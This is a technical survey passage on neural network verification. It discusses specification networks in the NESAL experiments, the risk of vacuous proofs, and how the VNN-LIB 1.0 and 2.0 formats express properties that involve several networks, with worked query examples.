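P1 is a simpler relative of the stop-sign property. If a detector $g$ trained for class $c$ fires, the classifier $f$ must answer $c$:

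$$\{true\}\quad \vec{y}_1 \leftarrow f(\vec{x}) \wedge y_2 \leftarrow g(\vec{x})\quad \{y_2 = 1 \rightarrow \arg\max(\vec{y}_1) = c\}.$$

The negated postcondition in the query requires the detector to fire while some other class scores at least as high as $c$. Each other class is one alternative, so there are 9 for MNIST and 42 for GTSRB, where the classifiers kept all 43 outputs.

P2 uses an autoencoder $g$ to restrict the check to familiar images:

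$$\{true\}\quad \vec{y}_1 \leftarrow f(\vec{x}) \wedge \vec{y}_2 \leftarrow g(\vec{x})\quad \{(d(\vec{x}, \vec{y}_2) \le \varepsilon \wedge \arg\max(\vec{y}_1) = c) \rightarrow conf > \delta\}.$$

Here $d$ is the largest error on any pixel. For a classifier with $n$ outputs, the confidence simplifies to the score for $c$ minus $1/n$ times the sum of the other scores. If a digit classifier gives $c$ a score of 8 and every other class a score of 2, its confidence is $8 - 18/10 = 6.2$. The formula for P2 doesn't require the classification to be correct, although Xie and colleagues describe P2 as requiring the network to classify familiar images "correctly with high confidence". If $c$ is 3, a network that confidently mistakes a 7 for a 3 satisfies the formula.

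P3 is equivalence. It requires every output of $f$ to be within $\varepsilon$ of the corresponding output of a second classifier $g$:

$$\{true\}\quad \vec{y}_1 \leftarrow f(\vec{x}) \wedge \vec{y}_2 \leftarrow g(\vec{x})\quad \{d(\vec{y}_1, \vec{y}_2) \le \varepsilon\}.$$

None of the three properties applies a network twice or feeds one network's output into another, so the experiments cover only two of the four patterns that need more than one network application.

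For P2 and P3, $\varepsilon$ took ten values from 0.05 to 0.14, and for P2, $\delta$ also took the whole numbers from 1 to 20. Each dataset had 10 cases of P1 (one per class), 200 of P2 and 10 of P3. Xie and colleagues ran the full set five times with newly trained networks, for a total of 2,200 cases across both datasets. They used a 1.8 GHz Intel i5 processor with 8 GB of memory and stopped any case that took longer than 1,800 seconds.

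| Property and dataset | Inputs | Hidden neurons in $f$ | Hidden neurons in $g$ | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, MNIST | 784 | 3 × 10 | 3 × 10 | 50 | One timeout, otherwise counterexamples |
| P2, MNIST | 196 | 1 × 10 | 1 × 10 | 1,000 | All counterexamples |
| P3, MNIST | 784 | 3 × 20 | 3 × 20 | 50 | All counterexamples |
| P1, GTSRB | 256 | 3 × 12 | 3 × 5 | 50 | All proved |
| P2, GTSRB | 256 | 1 × 10 | 1 × 10 | 1,000 | All counterexamples |
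| P3, GTSRB | 256 | 3 × 35 | 3 × 35 | 50 | All counterexamples |

The test was less varied than the total of 2,200 suggests. An image that violates P2 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 1$ also violates it at every larger $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, so for a given class and pair of networks, that counterexample settles the other 199 cases. Likewise, one image on which two classifiers differ by more than 0.14 settles all ten cases of P3. If each repetition used the same networks for all thresholds, the experiments covered about 120 separate questions, 100 of them about P1.

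Xie and colleagues attribute the many counterexamples to training, because they did nothing to make the networks satisfy the properties. The properties were also very demanding. P3 requires two separately trained classifiers to give nearly the same scores on every possible image, including every pattern of noise. Taken literally, the precondition $\{true\}$ doesn't limit pixels to their normal range. A ReLU network is linear far enough out in any direction, so the gap between the two networks' outputs grows without limit unless their slopes match exactly.

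P1 on MNIST also covers noise, so some of its counterexamples may be mistakes by the detector rather than the classifier.

### Fifty proofs that may be empty

All the proofs were of P1 on GTSRB. In the extended version of their paper, Xie and colleagues suggest that the images' low resolution caused the networks to satisfy the property. In the conference version, they write that they believe the low resolution made P1 "vacuously true", because the detector did not detect the class.

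The one-neuron detector $g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ has a maximum output of 1 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. If the detection threshold were 1.2, the braking property would hold even for a controller that never brakes.

Neither version of the paper reports a test of this explanation, though a test would be cheap. The query

$$\exists \vec{x}.\ g(\vec{x}) = 1$$

involves only the detector, which has 15 hidden neurons. If it is unsatisfiable, the proof of P1 is empty. If it is satisfiable, the detector can fire on something, although that something might be noise. Running the detector on real signs of its class would be more informative still.

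This problem is well known in hardware verification. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes an estimate that about 20% of specifications pass vacuously when engineers first verify a new hardware design, and that a vacuous pass always points to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. With a specification network, the detector's training is another possible cause, because it can make a formula pass vacuously even when the formula is exactly what its author intended.

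### Counterexamples with and without the autoencoder

Xie and colleagues also wanted to know whether specification networks lead to more useful counterexamples. They removed the autoencoder from P2, which left a property of one network:

$$\{true\}\quad \vec{y}_1 \leftarrow f(\vec{x})\quad \{\arg\max(\vec{y}_1) = c \rightarrow conf > \delta\}.$$

They checked it on the MNIST networks with the original Marabou. The counterexamples were often random noise, and none resembled a real digit. For comparison, the paper shows two counterexamples to P2 and describes them as "substantially more meaningful and intuitive".

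The difference is plausible, but the evidence for it is a visual judgement of a few selected images. Toledo, Shriver and colleagues had already measured a similar effect in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (2021). They ran seven tools on a classifier of clothing images, with and without a generative network that produced all of the classifier's inputs. They scored each counterexample by having a larger generative model reconstruct it 100 times, then averaging the similarity between the reconstructions and the original. The median score was below 0.1 without the generative network and above 0.6 with it. The larger model was trained on the same clothing dataset, so it may share some of the smaller one's flaws, but a score at least lets other people repeat the comparison.

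NSV's autoencoder may also be unable to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, showed that autoencoders can reproduce inputs far from their training data almost perfectly, and that ReLU autoencoders are especially prone to this. They trained one on the digits 4, 5 and 7, then constructed an image that resembled none of them but had a reconstruction error of 0.014. The lowest error on any training image was 8.47. The problem did not appear for every choice of digits or every random start of training. But a verifier searches the whole input space for an image that the autoencoder reproduces well and the classifier is unsure about, so if an unfamiliar image meets both conditions, the verifier may well return it.

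The autoencoder condition could also be too strict. NSV's MNIST autoencoders had ten hidden neurons and had to reproduce each of 196 pixels to within 0.14 at most. Xie and colleagues don't report how many real digits pass that test. If few do, P2 covers few of the images the classifier was built for.

### How far the prototype reaches

The largest query contained 210 hidden neurons across its two networks. Xie and colleagues state that they were not interested in NSV's absolute performance or in how well it scales to huge networks. Small networks were enough for their main purpose, which was to show that a verifier built for one network can handle properties of two without a new solving algorithm.

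*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) lists NESAL among solver-based methods that cannot scale to large networks and high-dimensional inputs. Its evidence comes from measuring Marabou, rather than NSV, on the paper's own task. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* also points out that NESAL's experiments assume piecewise-linear networks, such as those with ReLU. Most image-generating networks end in a curved function such as the sigmoid, which the ReLU constraint's two linear cases can't describe exactly.

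Size is a particular problem for specification networks because their neurons are also part of the query. A detector has to be large enough to recognise its concept but small enough to verify. Xie and colleagues shrank the traffic signs to 16 × 16 pixels "to keep the verification tractable", and they attribute the detectors' failure to detect anything to this low resolution.

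## VNN-LIB 1.0: a format with room for one network

VNN-LIB has been the shared format for neural network verification queries since 2021, but its first version covers the inputs and outputs of only one network. Xie and colleagues had to extend Marabou's input language to express a property of two networks, and no other verifier could read properties written in the extended language.

### Where the format came from

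VNN-LIB developed alongside VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which has run every year since 2020. The second competition adopted ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB for specifications so that its twelve teams could run their tools on the same problems (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021, *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*).

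The paper usually cited for the format, *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (2023), came two years later. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues wanted to give neural network verification a common language and a shared collection of problems, as SMT-LIB had done for general-purpose solvers such as Z3. They kept ONNX for the network and borrowed part of SMT-LIB for the property.

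Their example is a network for adaptive cruise control. Its inputs are the car's speed, the relative speed of the car in front and the distance between the two, and its output is an acceleration, which must stay between −3 and 1. As a VNN-LIB 1.0 query, this becomes:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)    ; speed
(declare-const X_1 Real)    ; relative speed
(declare-const X_2 Real)    ; distance
(declare-const Y_0 Real)    ; acceleration

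(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 50.0))
(assert (>= X_1 -50.0))
(assert (<= X_1 50.0))
(assert (>= X_2 0.0))
(assert (<= X_2 150.0))

(assert (or (< Y_0 -3.0) (> Y_0 1.0)))
```

Operators come first, so `(<= X_0 50.0)` means $X_0 \le 50$. A solution has to satisfy every `assert` line. The last line negates the requirement because VNN-COMP treats the file as the definition of a counterexample, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Whoever writes the file has to do this negation by hand. Every input also needs separate constraints, which is why one image robustness query takes a couple of thousand lines, according to Cordeiro and colleagues.

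### What X and Y can't express

The query contains no reference to the network, which the user gives to the verifier as a separate ONNX file. Variable names connect the two. Roy and colleagues describe the convention that names beginning with X stand for input elements and names beginning with Y stand for output elements.

The letter in `Y_0` gives the variable's role and the number gives its position, so neither can identify a network. The stop-sign property needs the first outputs of both the controller and the detector, and both would be `Y_0`. Fairness has the same problem with only one network, because $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ would both start at `Y_0`. Inventing another name, such as `Z_0`, doesn't help, because no rule ties it to a network and its value could be anything.

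One possible fix is to continue the X and Y numbering from one network application to the next. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *Vehicle* for Marabou's own query language, which used the same naming convention as VNN-LIB 1.0. For the controller and detector, `X0` and `X1` would be the controller's inputs and `X2` and `X3` the detector's. This is backwards compatible, but the meaning of every variable depends on the order in which the user passes the networks to the verifier. VNN-LIB 2.0, which Daggitt (2025) announced in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, gives each network a name instead.

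### A format without a grammar

Version 1.0 also had no formal grammar, so there were no exact rules for which texts were valid queries. Each tool's developers wrote their own parser, and according to Ladner and colleagues the tools ended up accepting subtly different languages. For example, the sample query in Roy and colleagues' paper uses `X0` without declaring it, while an example in *TorchVNNLIB*, an article about a fast parser, first declares `X_0` as a real number. The documentation of *vnnlib*, a Python package, defines what it accepts by reference to another program, stating that it should handle everything Stan Bak's example parser for VNN-COMP did, and more.

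Demarchi and colleagues didn't settle the matter in their 2023 paper. They require variable names to match the identifiers in the ONNX file, which is a different rule from "X for inputs, Y for outputs". They also allow two notations for array elements. For example, in a 28 × 28 image, the pixel in row 2, column 3, counting from zero, is `X_2-3` in matrix notation. In unrolled notation, it has a single number. The paper's text describes numbering in row-major order, one row after another, which gives $2 \times 28 + 3 = 59$. But the formula printed beside the text uses column-major order, which gives $2 + 28 \times 3 = 86$. Developers will therefore constrain different pixels depending on whether they follow the text or the formula.

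The meaning of the output constraints was also unclear. Demarchi and colleagues describe them as safe zones, but under the competition's rules they describe a violation. If someone wrote the cruise-control file with $-3 \le Y_0 \le 1$ as the safe zone, a tool following the competition's rules would find an ordinary acceleration and report it as a counterexample.

Agate, a new verifier at VNN-COMP 2026 with its own parser, could not yet read strict inequalities, and using a non-strict inequality instead can change the result. If braking in the one-neuron example required an output of at least 1, the property would still hold, and a query with $f(x) < 1$ would be unsatisfiable. A query with $f(x) \le 1$ would instead return $(0.5, 1)$ as a counterexample, even though the output there is exactly 1 and satisfies the property.

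### Merging networks into one file

People who needed several networks worked around the format by merging them into one ONNX file before verification. For the one-neuron controller and detector, the merged network has one shared input and two outputs:

```
              +-- 2*X_0 + X_1 - 1 -- ReLU -- Y_0   (controller)
X_0, X_1 -----+
              +--   X_0 + X_1 - 1 -- ReLU -- Y_1   (detector)
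```

This is an ordinary network with one layer:

$$h(\vec{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\vec{x} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\right).$$

Version 1.0 can now express the query:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)    ; controller
(declare-const Y_1 Real)    ; detector

(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
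(assert (>= X_1 0.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))

(assert (>= Y_1 0.5))       ; the detector fires
(assert (< Y_0 0.5))        ; the controller does not brake
```

It is unsatisfiable, for the same reason as before. Because the two parts share an input, nobody can accidentally omit the constraint that both see the same image. But only the comments record which output belongs to which network, and verifiers ignore comments. If the merging script put the detector first, the same query would describe an image on which the controller brakes and the detector stays silent. The verifier would report such an image, for example $(0.5, 0.5)$, as a counterexample even though this behavior is harmless.

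Deeper networks merge in the same way. Their first layers are stacked in a single weight matrix, and each later layer has a matrix with zeros wherever a connection would cross from one network to the other. A user can chain two networks by connecting the output of the first to the input of the second, or apply one network to two inputs by putting two copies in the file and doubling the number of X variables. CAISAR, the platform that Alberti and colleagues describe, can merge networks automatically.

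At least five of the 30 benchmarks at VNN-COMP 2026 contain merged networks. In one, a generator produces a camera image of a car at a requested distance, a second network estimates the distance from that image, and the verifier checks that the two distances agree. Another joins a digit classifier to a network that distorts handwritten digits. A third combines a controller, a model of the controlled system's dynamics, and a safety certificate, which is a network meant to establish that the system stays safe.

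The descriptions of the other two benchmarks, LinearizeNN and ml4acopf, cite VNN-LIB's limitations as a reason for their design. LinearizeNN compares an aircraft's taxiing controller with a linear approximation of it, so the permitted output depends on the input. The benchmark adds a connection that carries the inputs through to the output side, then a linear layer for the comparison. In ml4acopf, a network predicts operating settings for a power grid, and the physical constraints on those settings involve sines and cosines. VNN-LIB has no trigonometric functions, so the benchmark includes the constraints in the ONNX file as extra layers. Both benchmarks therefore put part of the property in the "network", where someone who reads only the query won't see it.

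Some systems are not suited to merging. A learned database index, for example, can be a tree of networks in which the first network's prediction determines which network runs next. Verifiers handle this switch badly or not at all, so the NN4Sys benchmark uses one larger network trained to replace the tree. A proof about the larger network doesn't apply to the original tree.

### What merging costs

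Roy and colleagues object to merging partly because the ONNX file being verified is not what people deploy. The car runs a controller file, and perhaps a detector file, but the proof is about a third file that a script produced from them. Anyone who relies on the proof must also trust the script and rerun it whenever either network is retrained. Merging can also change the order of arithmetic operations, which affects rounding. Ladner and colleagues warn that this order can slightly change a network's computed output, which can decide whether a borderline counterexample counts.

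Their other objection is that the verifier cannot share bounds between copies of the same network. Verifiers calculate a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, partly to find which ReLUs can only be in one of their two cases. With inputs between 0 and 1, the sum inside the controller's ReLU lies between −1 and 2. If a property applies the controller to two inputs from this box, the same bounds are valid both times. But a merged file doesn't mark the two groups of neurons as copies, so the verifier calculates the bounds twice. This takes little computation for one neuron, but tight bounds for a large network can take a lot.

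A verifier that recognises the copies can also bound the difference between their outputs directly. If the two inputs differ by at most 0.1 in each pixel, the sums inside the two ReLUs differ by at most $2 \times 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3$. A ReLU never increases a difference, so the outputs also differ by at most 0.3. Bounding each copy separately shows only that both outputs lie between 0 and 2, which allows a difference of 2, and the verifier may have to split the problem into many cases to get back to 0.3. Roy and colleagues expect verifiers to be drastically more efficient when they are given information about copies, but they don't measure the gain.

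### Global specifications as a single graph

*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* turns merging into a general method for properties that apply one network to several inputs. A hyperproperty relates several runs of the same system to each other, as fairness and monotonicity do. The method surrounds $v$ copies of the network $f$ with two auxiliary networks:

- $net_{In}$ takes a point $\vec{w}$ from a box $W$ and produces the inputs $\vec{x}^{(1)}, \dots, \vec{x}^{(v)}$ to compare.
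- $net_{Sat}$ takes these inputs and the corresponding outputs of $f$, and returns a number that is at least 0 exactly when they meet the requirement.

Together they form one computational graph:

$$net'(\vec{w}) = net_{Sat}\big(\vec{x}^{(1)}, \dots, \vec{x}^{(v)}, f(\vec{x}^{(1)}), \dots, f(\vec{x}^{(v)})\big), \quad \text{where } (\vec{x}^{(1)}, \dots, \vec{x}^{(v)}) = net_{In}(\vec{w}).$$

*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* proves that $f$ satisfies the hyperproperty if and only if $net'(\vec{w}) \ge 0$ for every $\vec{w}$ in $W$. The query therefore always consists of a range for each X variable and the constraint $Y_0 < 0$, and everything specific to the property is in the graph.

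To check that the one-neuron controller's output never falls when $x_1$ rises, let $\vec{w} = (a, b, c)$, with all three values between 0 and 1, and define

$$net_{In}(a, b, c) = \big((\min(a,b),\, c),\ (\max(a,b),\, c)\big), \qquad net_{Sat} = y^{(2)} - y^{(1)}.$$

Here $y^{(1)}$ and $y^{(2)}$ are the controller's outputs for the two inputs. ReLUs can compute max and min exactly, since $\max(a,b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$ and $\min(a,b) = a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$. The controller gives $x_1$ a positive weight, so $net'$ is never negative and the property holds.

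Both inputs must share the value $c$. The paper's monotonicity example omits this condition and lets all the other features vary, which makes the requirement far too strong. The controller returns 1 on $(0.5, 1)$ and 0.2 on $(0.6, 0)$, so its output falls while $x_1$ rises, but only because $x_2$ dropped from 1 to 0. A network could satisfy the paper's definition only if its output depended on no feature except the one in question. The mistake does not affect the theorem, but it shows how easy it is to misstate a property when encoding it as a graph.

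More complicated requirements use $\min$ for "and" and $\max$ for "or". For fairness, $net_{In}$ produces one version of an applicant for each value of the sensitive feature, so a feature with five values needs five copies of $f$. The result is still a merged file, and both of Roy and colleagues' objections apply. The verifier must also accept graphs that branch and rejoin. According to the paper, α,β-CROWN, the overall winner of VNN-COMP 2026, could already do this in 2023. The paper reports no experiments.

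The formalism covers only one of the four patterns, a single network applied to several inputs. Its auxiliary networks have to be exact, which rules out trained ones. Otherwise, a trained image generator could serve as $net_{In}$, and a stop-sign detector could be part of $net_{Sat}$, which receives the inputs as well as the outputs.

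## VNN-LIB 2.0: named networks in one query

VNN-LIB 2.0 lets a query declare any number of networks, each with its own name and variables, so a query about a detector and a controller no longer needs a merged file. *Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) asked verification researchers for feedback on a rough draft in July 2025. Two of Daggitt's master's students mostly wrote the draft, with help from the Italian team behind the first version of the standard. The final standard followed on 14 December 2025.

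### Declarations and assertions

A query consists of a version number, one or more network declarations and a list of assertions. This declaration describes a controller that takes a colour image and returns a score for each of four commands:

```
(declare-network controller
  (declare-input  X float32 [1,3,224,224])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,4]))
```

`X` and `Y` are names for whole arrays. The number format and shape follow each name. Here the input is one image with three colour channels and 224 × 224 pixels, and the output is one row of four scores. In version 1.0, the letters X and Y marked which variables were inputs and which were outputs. The keywords now do that, so the arrays could have other names, such as `image` and `command`. One line declares this input, which would need 150,528 declarations in version 1.0.

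Assertions refer to individual array elements, with one index for each dimension. Indices start at zero, so `Y[0,3]` is the fourth score. Assertions can add, subtract and multiply numbers, compare the results with `>=`, `>`, `<=`, `<`, `==` and `!=`, and combine comparisons with `and` and `or`. They can also multiply two variables, so a specification can limit the straight-line distance between two images by bounding the sum of squared pixel differences. The language has no sine function, so the power-grid benchmark must still encode its physics in extra network layers.

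The language also has no "not" or "if". As in version 1.0, a query describes a counterexample, and its author has to negate the property by hand.

### The stop-sign query in full

For the one-neuron detector and controller, the declarations and assertions are:

```
(declare-network controller
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(declare-network detector
  (declare-input  U real [2])
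  (declare-output V real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))

(assert (== X[0] U[0]))
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))

(assert (>= V[0] 0.5))
(assert (< Y[0] 0.5))
```

The first four assertions keep the controller's pixels between 0 and 1. The next two give the detector the same image. The last two describe the dangerous case, in which the detector fires and the controller doesn't brake.

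A verifier should answer "unsatisfiable", for the reason already worked out by hand. This means that no image in the box makes the detector's output at least 0.5 while the controller's output stays below 0.5. The answer applies to the two ONNX files the user supplied, with their arithmetic treated as exact because the query uses the type `real`. It doesn't show that the detector recognises stop signs.

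The two equalities are easy to forget, and without them the two networks can receive different images. VNN-LIB 2.0 can't link inputs automatically, because some properties require them to differ. A fairness property, for example, requires two applicants to match on every feature except one.

### Which file belongs to which name

The query still doesn't contain the networks. The user supplies an ONNX file for each declared name when calling the verifier, through a command-line interface that the standard also defines. (The interface includes a `supports` command, with which a verifier reports what it can handle.)

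Each ONNX file must have the declared number of inputs and outputs, with matching shapes and number formats. In queries that use `real`, the number formats don't have to match. Declared inputs are matched to the file's inputs by order, not by name. For example, if a network takes an image and a list of camera settings, the first `declare-input` refers to whichever of the two comes first in the ONNX file.

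These checks catch many mistakes, but they can miss a swap between networks or inputs of the same shape. The one-neuron detector and controller each take two numbers and return one, so both still fit if someone swaps their files. A verifier would then return a harmless image as a counterexample, as it would if merged outputs were in the wrong order. With a realistic controller that returns four scores, the shapes would differ and the swap would cause an error. In a network with two cameras, swapping two inputs of the same shape also leaves the query well formed.

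### What the verifier has to decide

Version 2.0 comes with an exact definition of what a query means. Let $N$ be its network declarations, $A$ its assertions and $M$ the files that the user supplies. An assignment $\sigma$ gives a value to every element of every declared input. Running each network on its own inputs then fixes all the outputs. Write $\Delta(N, M, \sigma)$ for the resulting table of values. The query is satisfiable if

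$$\exists \sigma.\ \bigwedge_{a \in A} [\![a]\!]^{\Delta(N, M, \sigma)},$$

where $[\![a]\!]^{\Delta}$ is the truth value of assertion $a$ when its variables take their values from the table $\Delta$. In words, the question is whether one assignment to all the declared inputs makes every assertion true.

Suppose braking requires an output of at least 1.2, so the last assertion is `(< Y[0] 1.2)`. Setting both `X` and `U` to $(0.5, 1)$ gives $Y = 1$ and $V = 0.5$. All eight assertions are then true, so the query is satisfiable and this image is a counterexample. If `X` is $(0, 0)$ and `U` is $(1, 1)$, the last two assertions are also true, but the two equalities are false, so this assignment doesn't satisfy the query.

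Because the inputs determine the outputs, a verifier only has to report inputs, and anyone can check its answer by running the networks on them. According to Ladner and colleagues, the organisers of VNN-COMP 2026 discarded any outputs that the tools reported and calculated their own.

Every variable in version 2.0 belongs to a declared network, which rules out stray variables like `Z_0` in version 1.0. It also means users can't introduce their own variables, such as a distance in metres that the query converts into a network's units. They could declare an extra network that returns its input unchanged and use that input as a free variable, but it's usually simpler to convert the numbers beforehand.

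The designers also wrote the whole definition in Agda, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. *VNNLIB 2.0* (2026) is the archived version of this work, from the universities of Western Australia and Genoa. The Agda definition enforces consistency between the syntax and meaning of queries, and exposes ambiguities that are hard to spot in prose. It could also be used to prove properties of tools, such as that a compiler translates its input into the right query. It doesn't prove anything about existing verifiers, and the C++ parser that many of them may use is a separate program.

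### One network, two inputs

A declaration stands for one network application. To apply a network twice, the author declares it twice and adds `equal-to`. This query is about monotonicity. Its assertions describe a case in which raising the controller's first input lowers its output:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  A real [2])
  (declare-output B real [1]))

(declare-network f-copy
  (equal-to f)
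  (declare-input  C real [2])
  (declare-output D real [1]))

(assert (<= A[0] C[0]))
(assert (== A[1] C[1]))
(assert (> B[0] D[0]))
```

The typing rules require the inputs and outputs of `f-copy` to have the same shapes and number formats as those of `f`. The user must also supply the same model file for both, even if a different file computes the same function.

The line `(equal-to f)` has no effect on the right answer. If an author left it out and supplied the same file twice, the table of values would be the same for every assignment, so the query would be satisfiable in exactly the same cases. What changes is the information available to the verifier. In the example, the sums inside the two ReLUs are $2A_0 + A_1 - 1$ and $2C_0 + C_1 - 1$. Since $A_1 = C_1$, the second minus the first is

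$$2(C_0 - A_0) \ge 0.$$

A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so $D \ge B$, and the query is unsatisfiable. A verifier that takes the copy into account can use this argument without splitting the ReLUs into cases. One that only calculates a separate range for each output can't rule out $B > D$, because the two ranges are the same.

The verifier can also reuse one copy's bound for the other, but only if the bound covers the other copy's inputs. A bound calculated for applicants aged 20 to 40 may be wrong for a second applicant who can be 60.

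### Same structure, different weights

Retraining or compressing a network often keeps its structure but changes its numbers. To relate the original network to the modified one, the author can write `isomorphic-to` instead. The two files must then have the same graph structure, and the typing rules require the inputs and outputs to match in shape but not in number format.

An isomorphic network can't simply take over the other network's bounds, since its weights are different. But the verifier can match the neurons in pairs and follow the difference between them. If $h$ and $h'$ are the values entering a layer in the two networks, and $W$ and $W'$ are the layer's weights, the difference in the weighted sums is

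$$W'h' - Wh = W'(h' - h) + (W' - W)h.$$

The first term is the difference carried over from the previous layer. The second comes from the change in this layer's weights and is zero for two copies of the same network. Any change in the biases adds a constant.

Suppose that the one-neuron controller is a compressed version of

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2.03x_1 + 0.98x_2 - 1),$$

with weights rounded to 2 and 1. On the same image, the original's sum minus the compressed network's sum is $0.03x_1 - 0.02x_2$. With pixels between 0 and 1, this lies between −0.02 and 0.03, so the two outputs differ by at most 0.03. Separate ranges would give $[0, 2.01]$ for the original and $[0, 2]$ for the compressed version, which leaves room for a difference of 2.01.

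Whether a compressed network counts as isomorphic to the original depends on how engineers compress it. It does if they round the weights and leave the graph unchanged. However, common tools for quantising ONNX files insert nodes that convert between number formats, and a file with these extra nodes probably won't count as isomorphic. Whoever writes the query can then omit the line declaring the networks isomorphic. The query keeps its meaning, but the verifier has to find any useful similarity on its own.

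Neither statement may refer to a declaration that itself contains either statement. With three copies of `f`, for example, the second and third must both refer to the first. This rule prevents cycles and makes the relations easier for verifiers to track. The designers argue that it does not reduce expressive power, because equality and isomorphism are transitive. That is true if a query uses only one of the two relations, but mixing them can lose information.

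A property might require that a compressed network treat two similar applicants differently only if the original did too. This involves four applications, the original `f` and the compressed `g` each on both applicants. The query's writer can declare `f-copy` equal to `f` and `g` isomorphic to `f`. But `g-copy` can't refer to `g`, because `g` already has its own statement relating it to `f`. `g-copy` can only be declared isomorphic to `f`, so the query doesn't record that `g` and `g-copy` are the same network. This doesn't affect the answer, and a verifier could still detect that the two names have the same file.

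VNN-COMP 2026 included two benchmarks named after these uses, isomorphic_acasxu_2026 and monotonic_acasxu_2026. Ladner and colleagues list 50 instances of each, all available only in version 2.0.

### Chains and hidden layers

One network can feed another even though the syntax has no nested expression such as $f(g(z))$. The author declares both networks and equates the output of the first with the input of the second:

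```
(declare-network generator
  (declare-input  Z float32 [2])
  (declare-output W float32 [784]))

(declare-network classifier
  (declare-input  X float32 [784])
  (declare-output Y float32 [10]))

(assert (== X[0] W[0]))
(assert (== X[1] W[1]))
...
(assert (== X[783] W[783]))
```

NESAL needs an "if" in the postcondition to express this link, because its preconditions can't refer to outputs. VNN-LIB 2.0 doesn't separate preconditions from postconditions, so the link is an ordinary assertion. A complete query would also limit `Z` and describe the unwanted scores in `Y`.

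The equalities must hold exactly, which can cause problems when checking a counterexample. The verifier reports both `Z` and the image `X`. If its arithmetic differs slightly from the checker's, the checker's value of `W` may differ from `X` in the last digit. A verifier can avoid this by running the generator in the checker's program and copying the result into `X`. A merged file doesn't have this problem, because the image is never a separate input.

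Version 2.0 can also refer to values inside a network. A `declare-hidden` line names an array and gives its number format, its shape and the name of the corresponding value in the ONNX graph. This is close to what Cheng and colleagues needed for their Audi network, where a small classifier read one of the last layers to detect whether the road bent to the right. With invented sizes, the declarations could be:

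```
(declare-network waypoint
  (declare-input  X float32 [1,3,224,224])
  (declare-hidden H float32 [1,64] "features")
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,2]))

(declare-network bends-right
  (declare-input  C float32 [1,64])
  (declare-output D float32 [1,1]))
```

Sixty-four equalities between `H` and `C` complete the link, so both networks stay in their original files.

This query differs slightly from the one Cheng and colleagues checked, which started from the hidden neurons. In VNN-LIB 2.0, hidden values always come from running the whole network on some input, so a counterexample needs an array of pixels that produces those values. This makes counterexamples more informative, but it means the query includes the early layers that Cheng and colleagues left out. Verifying only the last layers still requires cutting the ONNX file.

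### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Computers can't store most real numbers exactly. The common format `float32` keeps 24 binary digits, and the processor rounds results to fit. Many verifiers ignore this rounding and treat every network as a function on the real numbers. To avoid excluding these tools, VNN-LIB 2.0 lets the query writer choose between `float32` and `real`. With `float32`, the query is about the network as it runs. With `real`, the verifier may ignore rounding, so a proof may not apply exactly to the running network. A query that uses `real` must use it for every variable.

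The two versions of a query can have different answers. Suppose that braking requires an output of at least 1, so that the last assertion in the stop-sign query is `(< Y[0] 1.0)`. Over the real numbers, the query is unsatisfiable, because the controller's output is never less than 1 when the detector fires. In `float32`, there is a counterexample:

$$x_1 = 0.5 - 2^{-24} \approx 0.49999994, \qquad x_2 = 1.$$

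The detector first adds its inputs. The exact sum, $1.5 - 2^{-24}$, lies halfway between two `float32` numbers, and the usual rule rounds it to 1.5. Subtracting 1 leaves 0.5, so the detector fires. The controller's calculation needs no rounding and gives $1 - 2^{-23}$, which is just below 1.

Even the order of addition matters. If the program adds the bias of −1 before $x_2$, the detector's output is slightly below 0.5 and this input is no longer a counterexample, but $x_1 = 0.5 - 2^{-25}$ becomes one. An error this small has no practical importance for braking, and with the original threshold of 0.5 both versions of the query are unsatisfiable. But such an error can make one verifier report a proof and another a counterexample.

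VNN-COMP 2026 settled such disputes by running the networks in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing ONNX files. If that program added the numbers in the first order, the input above would count as a correct counterexample, and a tool that had proved the property over the real numbers would lose 150 points. A correct answer earned 10. To allow for small differences in arithmetic, the organisers also gave full points for a counterexample whose inputs satisfied the specification exactly and whose outputs missed by at most $10^{-4}$, but it couldn't be used against tools that had reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that this is a compromise, since the reference program also calculates with limited precision.

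#### Network theories

Behind the choice of number format is a concept that the designers call a network theory. It supplies everything about networks that VNN-LIB itself leaves open:

- the number formats, with their arithmetic and comparisons
- the model files and the function each one computes
- the values inside a network that a query can refer to
- the conditions under which two models are isomorphic

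VNN-LIB needs network theories because its queries are incomplete without the ONNX files, whereas an SMT-LIB query contains everything a solver needs and has a fixed meaning. ONNX describes its operators informally and keeps changing, so a definition tied to one version would soon be out of date. With network theories, the rules for declarations and assertions can stay the same while the theory changes.

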